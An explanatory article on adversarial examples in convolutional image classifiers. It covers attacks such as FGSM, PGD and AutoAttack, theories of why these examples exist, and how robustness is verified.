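# Adversarial examples in convolutional networks and how to repair a network after they are found

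## What is an adversarial example, and how is one found?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The best-studied cases concern convolutional neural networks that sort images into classes. Such a network can label almost every ordinary test image correctly and still mislabel altered copies that look the same to a person. Engineers therefore need to find such inputs before an attacker does, and then repair the network.

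### From pixels to a label

The network receives an image as a grid of numbers, with one number per pixel for a greyscale image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour one. These numbers pass through convolution layers, pooling layers and fully connected layers, as Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) describe in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.

A convolution layer slides a small filter across the image, usually a square of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 weights. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and writes the sum into a new grid called a feature map. The weights stay the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the image, and the layer needs few weights. Each layer has many filters, and each filter produces its own map. An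 activation function is then applied to every number in the maps. The most common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), computes max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Pooling then shrinks the maps, typically by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. The network repeats these steps a few times and then applies fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The last of these layers produces one score per class, and the network chooses the class with the largest score as the label.

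In *Repair of Convolutional Neural Networks using Convex Optimization*, Guidotti and Leofante built a small network for images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. A 5 × 5 filter fits into such an image at 24 positions across and 24 down, so the first feature maps measure 24 × 24, and pooling halves them to 12 × 12. A second round of filtering and pooling reduces them to 8 × 8 and then 4 × 4, which leaves 800 numbers across all the feature maps. One fully connected layer turns these into 500 numbers, and another turns the 500 into ten scores, one for each digit. Those two layers hold 405,510 weights and biases, while a single 5 × 5 filter on a greyscale image has 26.

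Training sets the weights, and for that it needs a loss, a number that grows as the scores depart from the right answer. The usual choice is cross-entropy. It first converts the scores z₁, …, z_K into probabilities,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and then takes L = −log p_y, where y is the correct class. If the correct class scores 2 and two others score 1 and 0, its probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If the scores of the first two classes trade places, the label is wrong and the loss rises to 1.41. When researchers report a network's "confidence" in a label, they mean this probability.

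The gradient of the loss measures, separately for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The backpropagation algorithm computes this gradient in one backward pass through the layers. Training repeats this many thousands of times, each time moving every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and uses the same algorithm to compute how the loss changes with each pixel of one image. Most attacks start from this second gradient, written ∇ₓL.

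Nearly all experiments in this field use the same few collections of images. MNIST has 60,000 greyscale handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, with 784 pixels each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. They are in colour but only 32 × 32 pixels, so each image is 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has about a million pictures in 1,000 classes, and at several hundred pixels on a side they are much closer to ordinary photographs. A result on MNIST is weak evidence of what will happen on ImageNet, and much of the work on repairing networks has used only the smaller collections.

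### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image x that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label t. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, to find an altered image x′ that minimised a weighted sum of two quantities: its distance from x, and the network's loss with t treated as the correct label. They varied the weighting to make the distance as small as possible while the network still classified x′ as t. The search was slow, but it succeeded against AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. It produced pictures of different things that looked unaltered but that AlexNet all labelled "ostrich".

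The direction of a change to an image matters more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added enough random noise to MNIST digits to make them hard to read, and the network still labelled about half of them correctly. It labelled none of the adversarial examples correctly, although these had been changed far less. Random noise changes some pixels in ways that favour a wrong answer and others in ways that count against it, and over a whole image these effects tend to cancel.

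The field's best-known picture came a year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007 to fool GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network built at Google. The network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the caption under the reprint in *Convolutional neural networks*.

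Many retellings of the panda example leave out that the change would disappear if the picture were saved as an ordinary image file. Goodfellow explains in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the attack altered the 32-bit numbers that enter the network, and that the alteration is too small to show up in the 8-bit version of the picture. An attacker who has to submit files needs a somewhat larger change.

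### How much change is allowed

To compare attacks, researchers fix a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change they allow, and a norm, the rule for measuring it. Let δ = x′ − x be the list of changes to the individual numbers. The two common norms are

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|  and  ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²).

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, no matter how many numbers change. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance.

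An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks commonly work with that number divided by 255. The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), therefore lets each value change by up to eight brightness levels. A value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values in the image may change this much at once. The budget for ImageNet is often 4/255. The budget for MNIST is far larger, 0.25 or 0.3, because nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank paper. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that people have no trouble reading digits altered by 0.25.

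Under an ℓ2 budget, an attacker can change a few values a lot or every value slightly. With ε = 0.5, a common budget for CIFAR-10, the attacker could change a single value by 127 of the 255 levels, or every value in the image by little more than two levels.

Both norms are rough stand-ins for what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes no difference that a viewer cares about, but it counts as a very large change under either norm. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses ℓ∞ and leaves better measures of visual similarity to future research. Any claim of robustness holds for one norm and one ε, so a network that withstands perturbations of 8/255 may fail at 12/255, or when someone puts a sticker on the object being photographed.

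### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute ∇ₓL exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the results, which are sometimes all the class scores and sometimes just the label. If the scores are available, trial and error can be effective. The attacker changes the image at random, keeps the change if the correct class's score drops, and repeats this a few thousand times.

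Adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network often fools others as well. Szegedy and colleagues found this between networks of different design, and between networks trained on separate halves of the MNIST training images. Keeping a network's weights secret therefore gives limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute for the same task, use the substitute's weights to make adversarial examples, and send them to the real target without querying it first.

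Keeping a network's weights secret gives some protection, because transferred examples are weaker than those computed on the target itself. In MNIST tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, one network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples computed on it, but only 40.9% of those computed on a different, more resistant network. Mądry and colleagues saw the same gap in networks trained to withstand attack. Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 46% of the test images correctly under their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% under transferred attacks. The white-box figure is more useful for testing a network, because weights can leak and attackers can build better substitute networks.

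### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search of 2013 with a single calculation. For small changes, the loss behaves almost like a straight line:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ δᵢgᵢ,

where gᵢ is the entry of ∇ₓL for pixel value i. Suppose that no δᵢ may exceed ε in size. The sum is then largest when every value moves by the full ε, upwards where gᵢ is positive and downwards where it is negative. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

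x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

with θ for the weights and y for the correct label. Afterwards the attacker clips any value that has left the valid range. To steer the network towards a particular wrong label, the attacker uses the loss for that label instead and steps in the direction that lowers it.

The fast gradient sign method needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of the altered digits. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images at ε = 0.1, but the images had been rescaled, so this budget is hard to compare with 8/255. The frequent success of such a crude method also gave a clue to why adversarial examples exist.

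FGSM finds the worst possible change only where the loss follows its straight-line approximation. This is the case for logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes. One such model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error after the attack. In a deep network, the gradient at x becomes a less reliable guide to the loss farther from x, so one big step can overshoot or go in a poor direction. FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, so resisting it is only weak evidence that a network is robust.

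### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take small steps and compute the gradient afresh after each one. Mądry and colleagues made this the standard attack under the name of projected gradient descent (PGD):

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, smaller than ε, and Π is the projection, which returns any point outside the budget to the nearest point within it. (The attack increases the loss; "descent" refers to minimizing the negative of that loss.) Under the ℓ∞ norm, the projection simply limits how far each pixel can move from its original value. For example, if a pixel starts at 120, with a budget of eight levels and steps of two, and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stays there because the projection cancels every further step up. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the value moves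 back down, which can't happen in FGSM because it takes only one step.

PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and a careful tester runs it several times from different points because the loss has many separate local maxima. To see how much the starting point mattered, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at maxima that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD would withstand all such attacks. They allowed that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist where following gradients does not lead.

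The conjecture is about the best attack that gradients allow, and a given run of PGD may be much weaker. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to the step size, which the tester has to guess, and to the cross-entropy loss. For example, multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its labels, so the network is exactly as vulnerable as before. But the probability of the correct class becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD doesn't change the pixels and the network appears robust. Some published defences had this property without any intent to deceive.

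### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein answered with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that leaves nothing for the tester to tune. Two of the four are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They begin with steps of 2ε, check their progress at intervals, and halve the step when fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss or when the best result has stopped improving; after each halving they resume from the best point so far. One of these versions climbs the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio, which in its basic form is

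−(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the trick described above no longer hides anything. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label instead of the largest loss within a budget. Square Attack, the fourth, is a black-box method: it makes random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and uses no gradients at all. AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail on it.

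A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Its clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the images are unaltered. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, taken from recent papers on defences, and compared the results with the papers' claims. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in 48 cases, and in 13 of those it was lower by more than ten percentage points. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 networks. The first is from Mądry and colleagues, and the others are from defences that Atzmon, Xiao and Pang each published with colleagues in 2019 and 2020. The budget is either 8/255 or 0.031, which are practically the same.

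| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD version, cross-entropy | PGD version, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four together | Published claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
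| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

On the first network, the gradient-based attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other, which is some reason to trust the result. On the others, their results differ widely. The cross-entropy version of PGD hardly lowered the accuracy of Atzmon's and Pang's networks, but it cut that of Xiao's by about half. FAB fooled Xiao's network on none of the images it had classified correctly, while random search, which does not use the weights, brought the accuracy down to 20%. These differences are the reason to run different kinds of attack together, as AutoAttack does. AutoAttack became the standard first test for a new defence partly for this reason, and also because it takes about as much computing as the evaluations it replaced and authors cannot make their defence look stronger by tuning the attacks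 badly. Croce and Hein asked only that it be the minimum test. An attack designed for a particular defence may still do better.

### What a failed attack is worth

A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled on that image, because anyone can run the network on the altered version and see the wrong label. If an attack fails, a better search might still succeed, so the failure doesn't prove that the network is robust. Pang's network had 89.48% robust accuracy against one competent attack and 0.00% against another, and the second result could not have been predicted from the first. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and better attacks can only lower it.

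A lower bound on a network's accuracy under attack requires a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the label. One MNIST network in Croce and Hein's comparison has both an upper and a lower bound. At ε = 0.3, AutoAttack left 93.96% of the test images correctly classified, and the network's developers had proved that no attack within that budget could bring the figure below 93.32%. Most networks have only the upper bound that an attack provides.

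## Why do image classifiers have adversarial examples?

Researchers have proposed many explanations since 2013 but have not agreed on one, according to the review in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). The cause matters for repair. An engineer may be able to correct adversarial examples one by one if they are accidents of one training run, but an attacker will find new ones after every correction if they follow from the images themselves or from the number of pixels.

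### Small changes that add up

Early speculation blamed extreme nonlinearity: perhaps a deep network's scores bend so sharply that tiny pockets of error lie between the training images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier computes a score w·x = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, and a change δ adds Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ to it. With the fast gradient sign method, an attacker can match every change to the sign of its weight and so raise the score by

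ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| = εmn,

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The budget limits each input separately, so the total can grow with n while ε stays the same.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If every weight in a linear classifier has size 0.01 and each input changes by ε = 8/255 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.017. The aligned change has about 55 times the effect, even though each input changes by the same amount in both cases. In a two-class logistic classifier, a shift of 0.96 is enough to flip any label given with less than 72% confidence.

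Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers choose ReLU and similar functions because nearly linear networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted an MNIST network's ten scores as they moved an image along the attack direction. The scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range, which doesn't fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. Near-linearity also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. The researchers computed adversarial examples on a deep network and tested them on a purely linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Averaging twelve networks offered little protection, since an attack on the whole group still succeeded on 91.1% of the digits.

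There are two main objections to the linearity theory. The first is that a ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions and is exactly linear only within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial counterpart usually lie in different regions, and that the attack direction crosses more regions than a random direction does. This refutes the strict version of the theory, in which both images share a region. It weakens the sum above less, because a score can still climb fairly steadily across many regions. The second objection, made by Tanay and Griffin in 2016 and recounted in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, is that linearity isn't sufficient. They blamed the position of the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. If the boundary tilts so that it passes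 close to the images along directions in which real images hardly vary, a small step in such a direction crosses it.

If linearity causes adversarial examples, the fault can in principle be fixed. A network with a hidden layer can represent a function that stays flat around every training image, but ordinary training doesn't require it to. Goodfellow and colleagues tried radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near particular points. A shallow one still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. But such networks generalise poorly, and the researchers couldn't train deep versions that both resisted attack and fitted the training data. They suspected that making a network easier to train also makes it easier to fool.

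### Useful patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the images. They call any function f that turns an image into a number a feature. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and f scaled to average zero, the feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over images. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst change within the budget to each image:

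E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful but non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary images, but small adversarial changes to an image can make it misleading. Training for accuracy can make a network rely on any useful feature, so it does not favor an animal's ears over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network. They then took each training image, chose another label for it, and computed a small change (at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm for CIFAR-10) that made the network give that label. They stored the altered image under the new label, so an image that still looked like a dog might now be labelled a cat. Then they trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

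In one version, they drew the new labels at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule that gave every image of a class the same wrong label. The fixed rule makes the test harder because visible shapes consistently go with the wrong label, so a network that learned to label by shape would misclassify nearly all the clean test images. The table gives the clean-test accuracies for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into a few broad classes.

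| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The changes that fooled the first network must therefore have carried information that also helps to classify real images.

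In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build new images that produced nearly the same activity in its next-to-last layer as the originals did. They started each search from an unrelated image, so that patterns the robust network ignored would no longer predict the label. Ordinary training on the new set produced a network with good clean accuracy and substantial robustness on the original test images. This is strong evidence that the training data affect robustness, although the researchers needed a robust network to make the set.

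*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces six comments on this work published in the online journal Distill. Two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, had been sceptical, but they rebuilt the relabelling experiment and obtained the same effect. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) examines whether the attack had added faint traces of robust features to the images. After training on the random-label set, a linear classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, so some of that set's result comes from leakage. After training on the fixed-rule set, it reached only 6.81%, below chance. The table's lower figures, which come from the fixed-rule set, are therefore more trustworthy evidence.

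*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presents adversarial examples that a new network learns almost nothing from. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks and searched for changes that fooled the target while the ten still gave the right label. At 8/255, these changes fooled the target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD changes transferred 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment, a network trained on the new examples labelled 2.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD examples.

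Nakkiran also built a data set without any delicate patterns. It contained all-black and all-white pictures with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule separates the two kinds of picture perfectly, even when pixels change by 0.9. But a convolutional network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image when pixels changed by 0.01. The same network had been robust after its first pass through the data.

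Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that such "bugs" exist and that they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that fixing bugs won't be enough as long as networks also use fragile patterns that predict the label. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both categories and treats them as separate things to measure.

The relabelling experiment is the best evidence for any of the explanations, because it produced a surprising result that sceptics then reproduced. The definition of a feature is weaker, since Nakkiran objected that it gives every data set non-robust features, and nobody can yet list the ones in CIFAR-10. For repair, the experiment means that reducing overfitting would remove some adversarial examples, but the rest will persist until training or the data discourage the network from relying on fragile patterns.

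### The geometry of many dimensions

An image made of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, where distances and volumes behave in unfamiliar ways. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) isolates this effect with a task whose two classes are points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. Yet PGD, confined to the inner sphere, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on it. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

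The explanation is that nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever direction one takes as north. A cap of errors around the pole must extend almost to the equator before it covers even 1% of the surface, and by then most points are near it. Any other shape of the same area comes closer still. If p is the accuracy on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

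Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the bell curve. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and one error in a million gives 0.21. Errors become 10,000 times rarer, and the safe distance only doubles.

The theorem requires points spread evenly over a sphere and an error rate above zero, so it doesn't show that errors are unavoidable. With enough training data, a network with squared activations, which suit this task, reached zero error and had no adversarial examples. Photographs also don't fill a sphere evenly. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images, with an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from an image to the nearest error. For a real convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was only 1.3. The geometry of MNIST would therefore allow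 far more robustness than that network had.

Ford and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, avoid assumptions about photographs by adding random noise to them. Suppose that a network mislabels a fraction μ of the copies of an image when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. At least half of the noisy copies then lie within σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an image that the network mislabels. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, that distance is 0.23, while the noise alone moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5. The bound is exact for Gaussian noise, but it applies to distances from the noisy copies, not from the clean photograph. It also suggests a remedy, because networks that make fewer mistakes in noise can have more distant errors.

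Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a more general result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Consider a class whose label covers at most half of all possible images. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

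Here U is the class's highest probability density. If the class were spread evenly over all possible images, U would be 1, and a perturbation budget of 1 would be enough to cause an error on 99.97% of them.

Real image classes are far more concentrated than that. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image kept to half of its range, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, far above the usual ℓ2 limit on perturbations of 0.5. The guarantee is weaker still under the ℓ∞ norm. Shafahi and colleagues also point out that a classifier may avoid the theorem's conclusion by answering "don't know", though an attacker could then push images into that category.

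Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. The best achievable robustness scales exactly with the size of the picture, so the extra dimensions make no fundamental difference. However, ordinarily trained networks became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which suggests a weakness in training. CIFAR-10 images were far more vulnerable than MNIST digits enlarged to nearly the same number of values, which the researchers attributed to the greater variety within CIFAR-10's classes.

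People still recognise the panda after the attack, which is a natural objection to any claim that robust classification is impossible. A theorem about every possible classifier also applies to people, so the usual budgets must fall outside the range where it forces errors. At a large ε, those errors may not be real mistakes, because the theorem's definition of an error includes every change of label, even when the altered picture really does show something else. However, human performance doesn't show that a network of a given size can learn the same robustness from 50,000 small pictures.

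Newer work has not shown that the geometry fully explains adversarial examples. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) tests several kinds of network, including some built for robustness, on images of increasing dimension. Attacks became easier as the dimension rose, but the data violated key assumptions of the theorems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the sphere results as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

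### The price in data, accuracy and size

Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes of points in d dimensions, scattered around opposite centres θ and −θ with equal Gaussian noise in every direction. They set the noise so that one training example is enough for good clean accuracy. To withstand ℓ∞ changes, a learner needs on the order of √d examples, according to the version of the result in *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023). For d = 3,072, √d is about 55.

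The linear sum helps to explain the difference. Weights estimated from one example contain that example's noise in every coordinate. The effects of this noise largely cancel on a new, unaltered point, but an attacker can align a change to the input with the noise so that the effects add up. Averaging over more examples shrinks the noise in the weights. The √d figure applies to this Gaussian model and doesn't predict how many photographs a real network needs, but it implies that more data could help.

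Making a classifier robust may also lower its accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in a simple setting that high clean accuracy and high robustness can be incompatible. Suppose, for example, that one feature is right 95% of the time and that the attacker cannot change it. Another 3,072 features each lean towards the correct class by 0.06, with noise of standard deviation 1. Together, these weak features give the right label 99.96% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.12 can reverse the lean of every weak feature, which reduces their combined accuracy to 0.04%. A classifier that ignores them is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

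Whether accuracy and robustness conflict depends on how the data are distributed. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem in which some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust, but ordinary training produces one that is accurate but not robust. In that problem, the training objective causes the lack of robustness, which can be fixed without losing accuracy.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides the error under attack into natural error, on images that the network mislabels without any attack, and boundary error, on images that it labels correctly but that lie within ε of an image it labels differently. The network by Mądry and colleagues in the AutoAttack comparison misclassified 12.86% of clean images and at least 55.96% under attack, so its boundary error was at least 43.10%. Reducing boundary error means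 moving the decision boundary away from correctly labelled images, which may put other images on the wrong side.

A network may also have adversarial examples because it is too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied functions that fit N training examples with d input values each. A function can fit the examples with about N adjustable parameters, but it needs about N × d to fit them smoothly, so that no small change in the input causes a large change in the output. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, N × d is about 154 million. With P parameters, the steepest slope of the fitted function is at least on the order of √(Nd/P), so quadrupling the parameters halves this minimum.

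Their proof assumes that the parameters are of moderate size, that the function changes smoothly as they vary, and that the labels are noisy and the function fits them to below the noise level. It also assumes isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all the data. Photographs may not satisfy this. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), a parameter count proportional to N may be enough for general data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that later theory extends such laws to common classification losses. In every version, size is necessary for a smooth fit. A large network can fit the data smoothly, but ordinary training may still produce a steep function.

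### Features that share neurons

A newer explanation is that adversarial attacks exploit interference between the features a network represents. A layer with d neurons can represent d features along perpendicular directions without interference. If it has to represent more than d, some directions must overlap. This is called superposition, and it works well when only a few features are active at once. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson et al., 2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, a convolutional network that computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 numbers.

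Suppose that feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, a list of numbers with length 1. Reading off feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ),

and the sum is interference from the other features. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.044. If five other features are active at strength 1 with random signs, the interference is about 0.1. If an attacker could raise or lower 200 features by only 0.1 each, choosing every sign to match the overlap, it would be about 0.9. That could pass for a real feature. This is the linear argument again, applied to features inside the network instead of pixels.

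*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. The network can learn negative biases that cancel weak interference, but these protect it only while the total interference stays small. An attacker can create unwanted activity in one layer, which the next layer receives as input.

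The evidence that superposition makes networks vulnerable is strongest in artificial settings, where researchers know what the features are. In these settings, Stevinson and colleagues found that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. For image networks, they compared the directions of attacks with the interference between classes in the final layer. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the correlation grows as that layer narrows, but cautions that this measures classes in the last layer, not the features the network uses in earlier layers. It also cites an estimate of features per dimension that had a correlation of about 0.99 with vulnerability and fell under adversarial training. These correlations can't establish whether superposition causes the vulnerability or only accompanies it.

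The superposition explanation must also fit the results of the relabelling experiment. Interference found in only one network wouldn't teach a second network to classify clean images, so different networks would have to pack their features in similar ways. If superposition does cause adversarial examples, wider layers or fewer features should make networks less vulnerable to them, though having fewer features could reduce accuracy.

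*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* argues that adversarial examples arise because the set of all inputs a network assigns to a concept, such as "dog", has far too many dimensions. On this account, the "dog" set includes many images in which no person would see a dog, and it comes close to images of everything else. A robust network would need sets with far fewer dimensions. If this is right, correcting a list of adversarial examples would remove only isolated points from each set and leave the rest.

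### Is convolution to blame?

Very little of this depends on convolution. The linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked had no convolutional layers, and neither did the networks that failed on the spheres. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on adversarial images made with one network, the architectures that learned the most from those images were also the most susceptible to transferred attacks. This suggests that the architectures rely on similar patterns in the data.

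*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. These networks are untrained, so fragile patterns in training images can't be the whole explanation. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extends this line of theory. Convolution may still affect which perturbations work best, since it applies the same filters across the whole image. But replacing the convolution layers and training on the same images for accuracy alone would probably still produce a network with adversarial examples.

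## How can one prove that no adversarial example lies near an image?

A network that has adversarial examples may still have none near a particular image. Establishing this takes a proof, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. A program that searches for such proofs is called a verifier.

### The property to prove

Let f_j(x′) be the network's score for class j on an altered image x′, and let y be the correct class of the original image x. The network is locally robust at x if

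f_y(x′) > f_j(x′) for every class j ≠ y and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The difference f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) is the margin over class j. Local robustness holds if each margin's minimum within the budget is above zero. A counterexample is an x′ at which some margin is zero or negative. A CIFAR-10 network has nine margins to check for each image, and an ImageNet network has 999.

There are too many altered images to check one at a time. With ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. Verifiers instead treat pixel values as real numbers and analyze the whole set at once. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this set is a box with one dimension per pixel value. The box includes images that, like the altered panda, no 8-bit file can store.

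A verifier is sound if it never reports that a network is robust when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes return "unknown" for a robust network. Many tools run an attack such as PGD first and look for a proof only if the attack fails.

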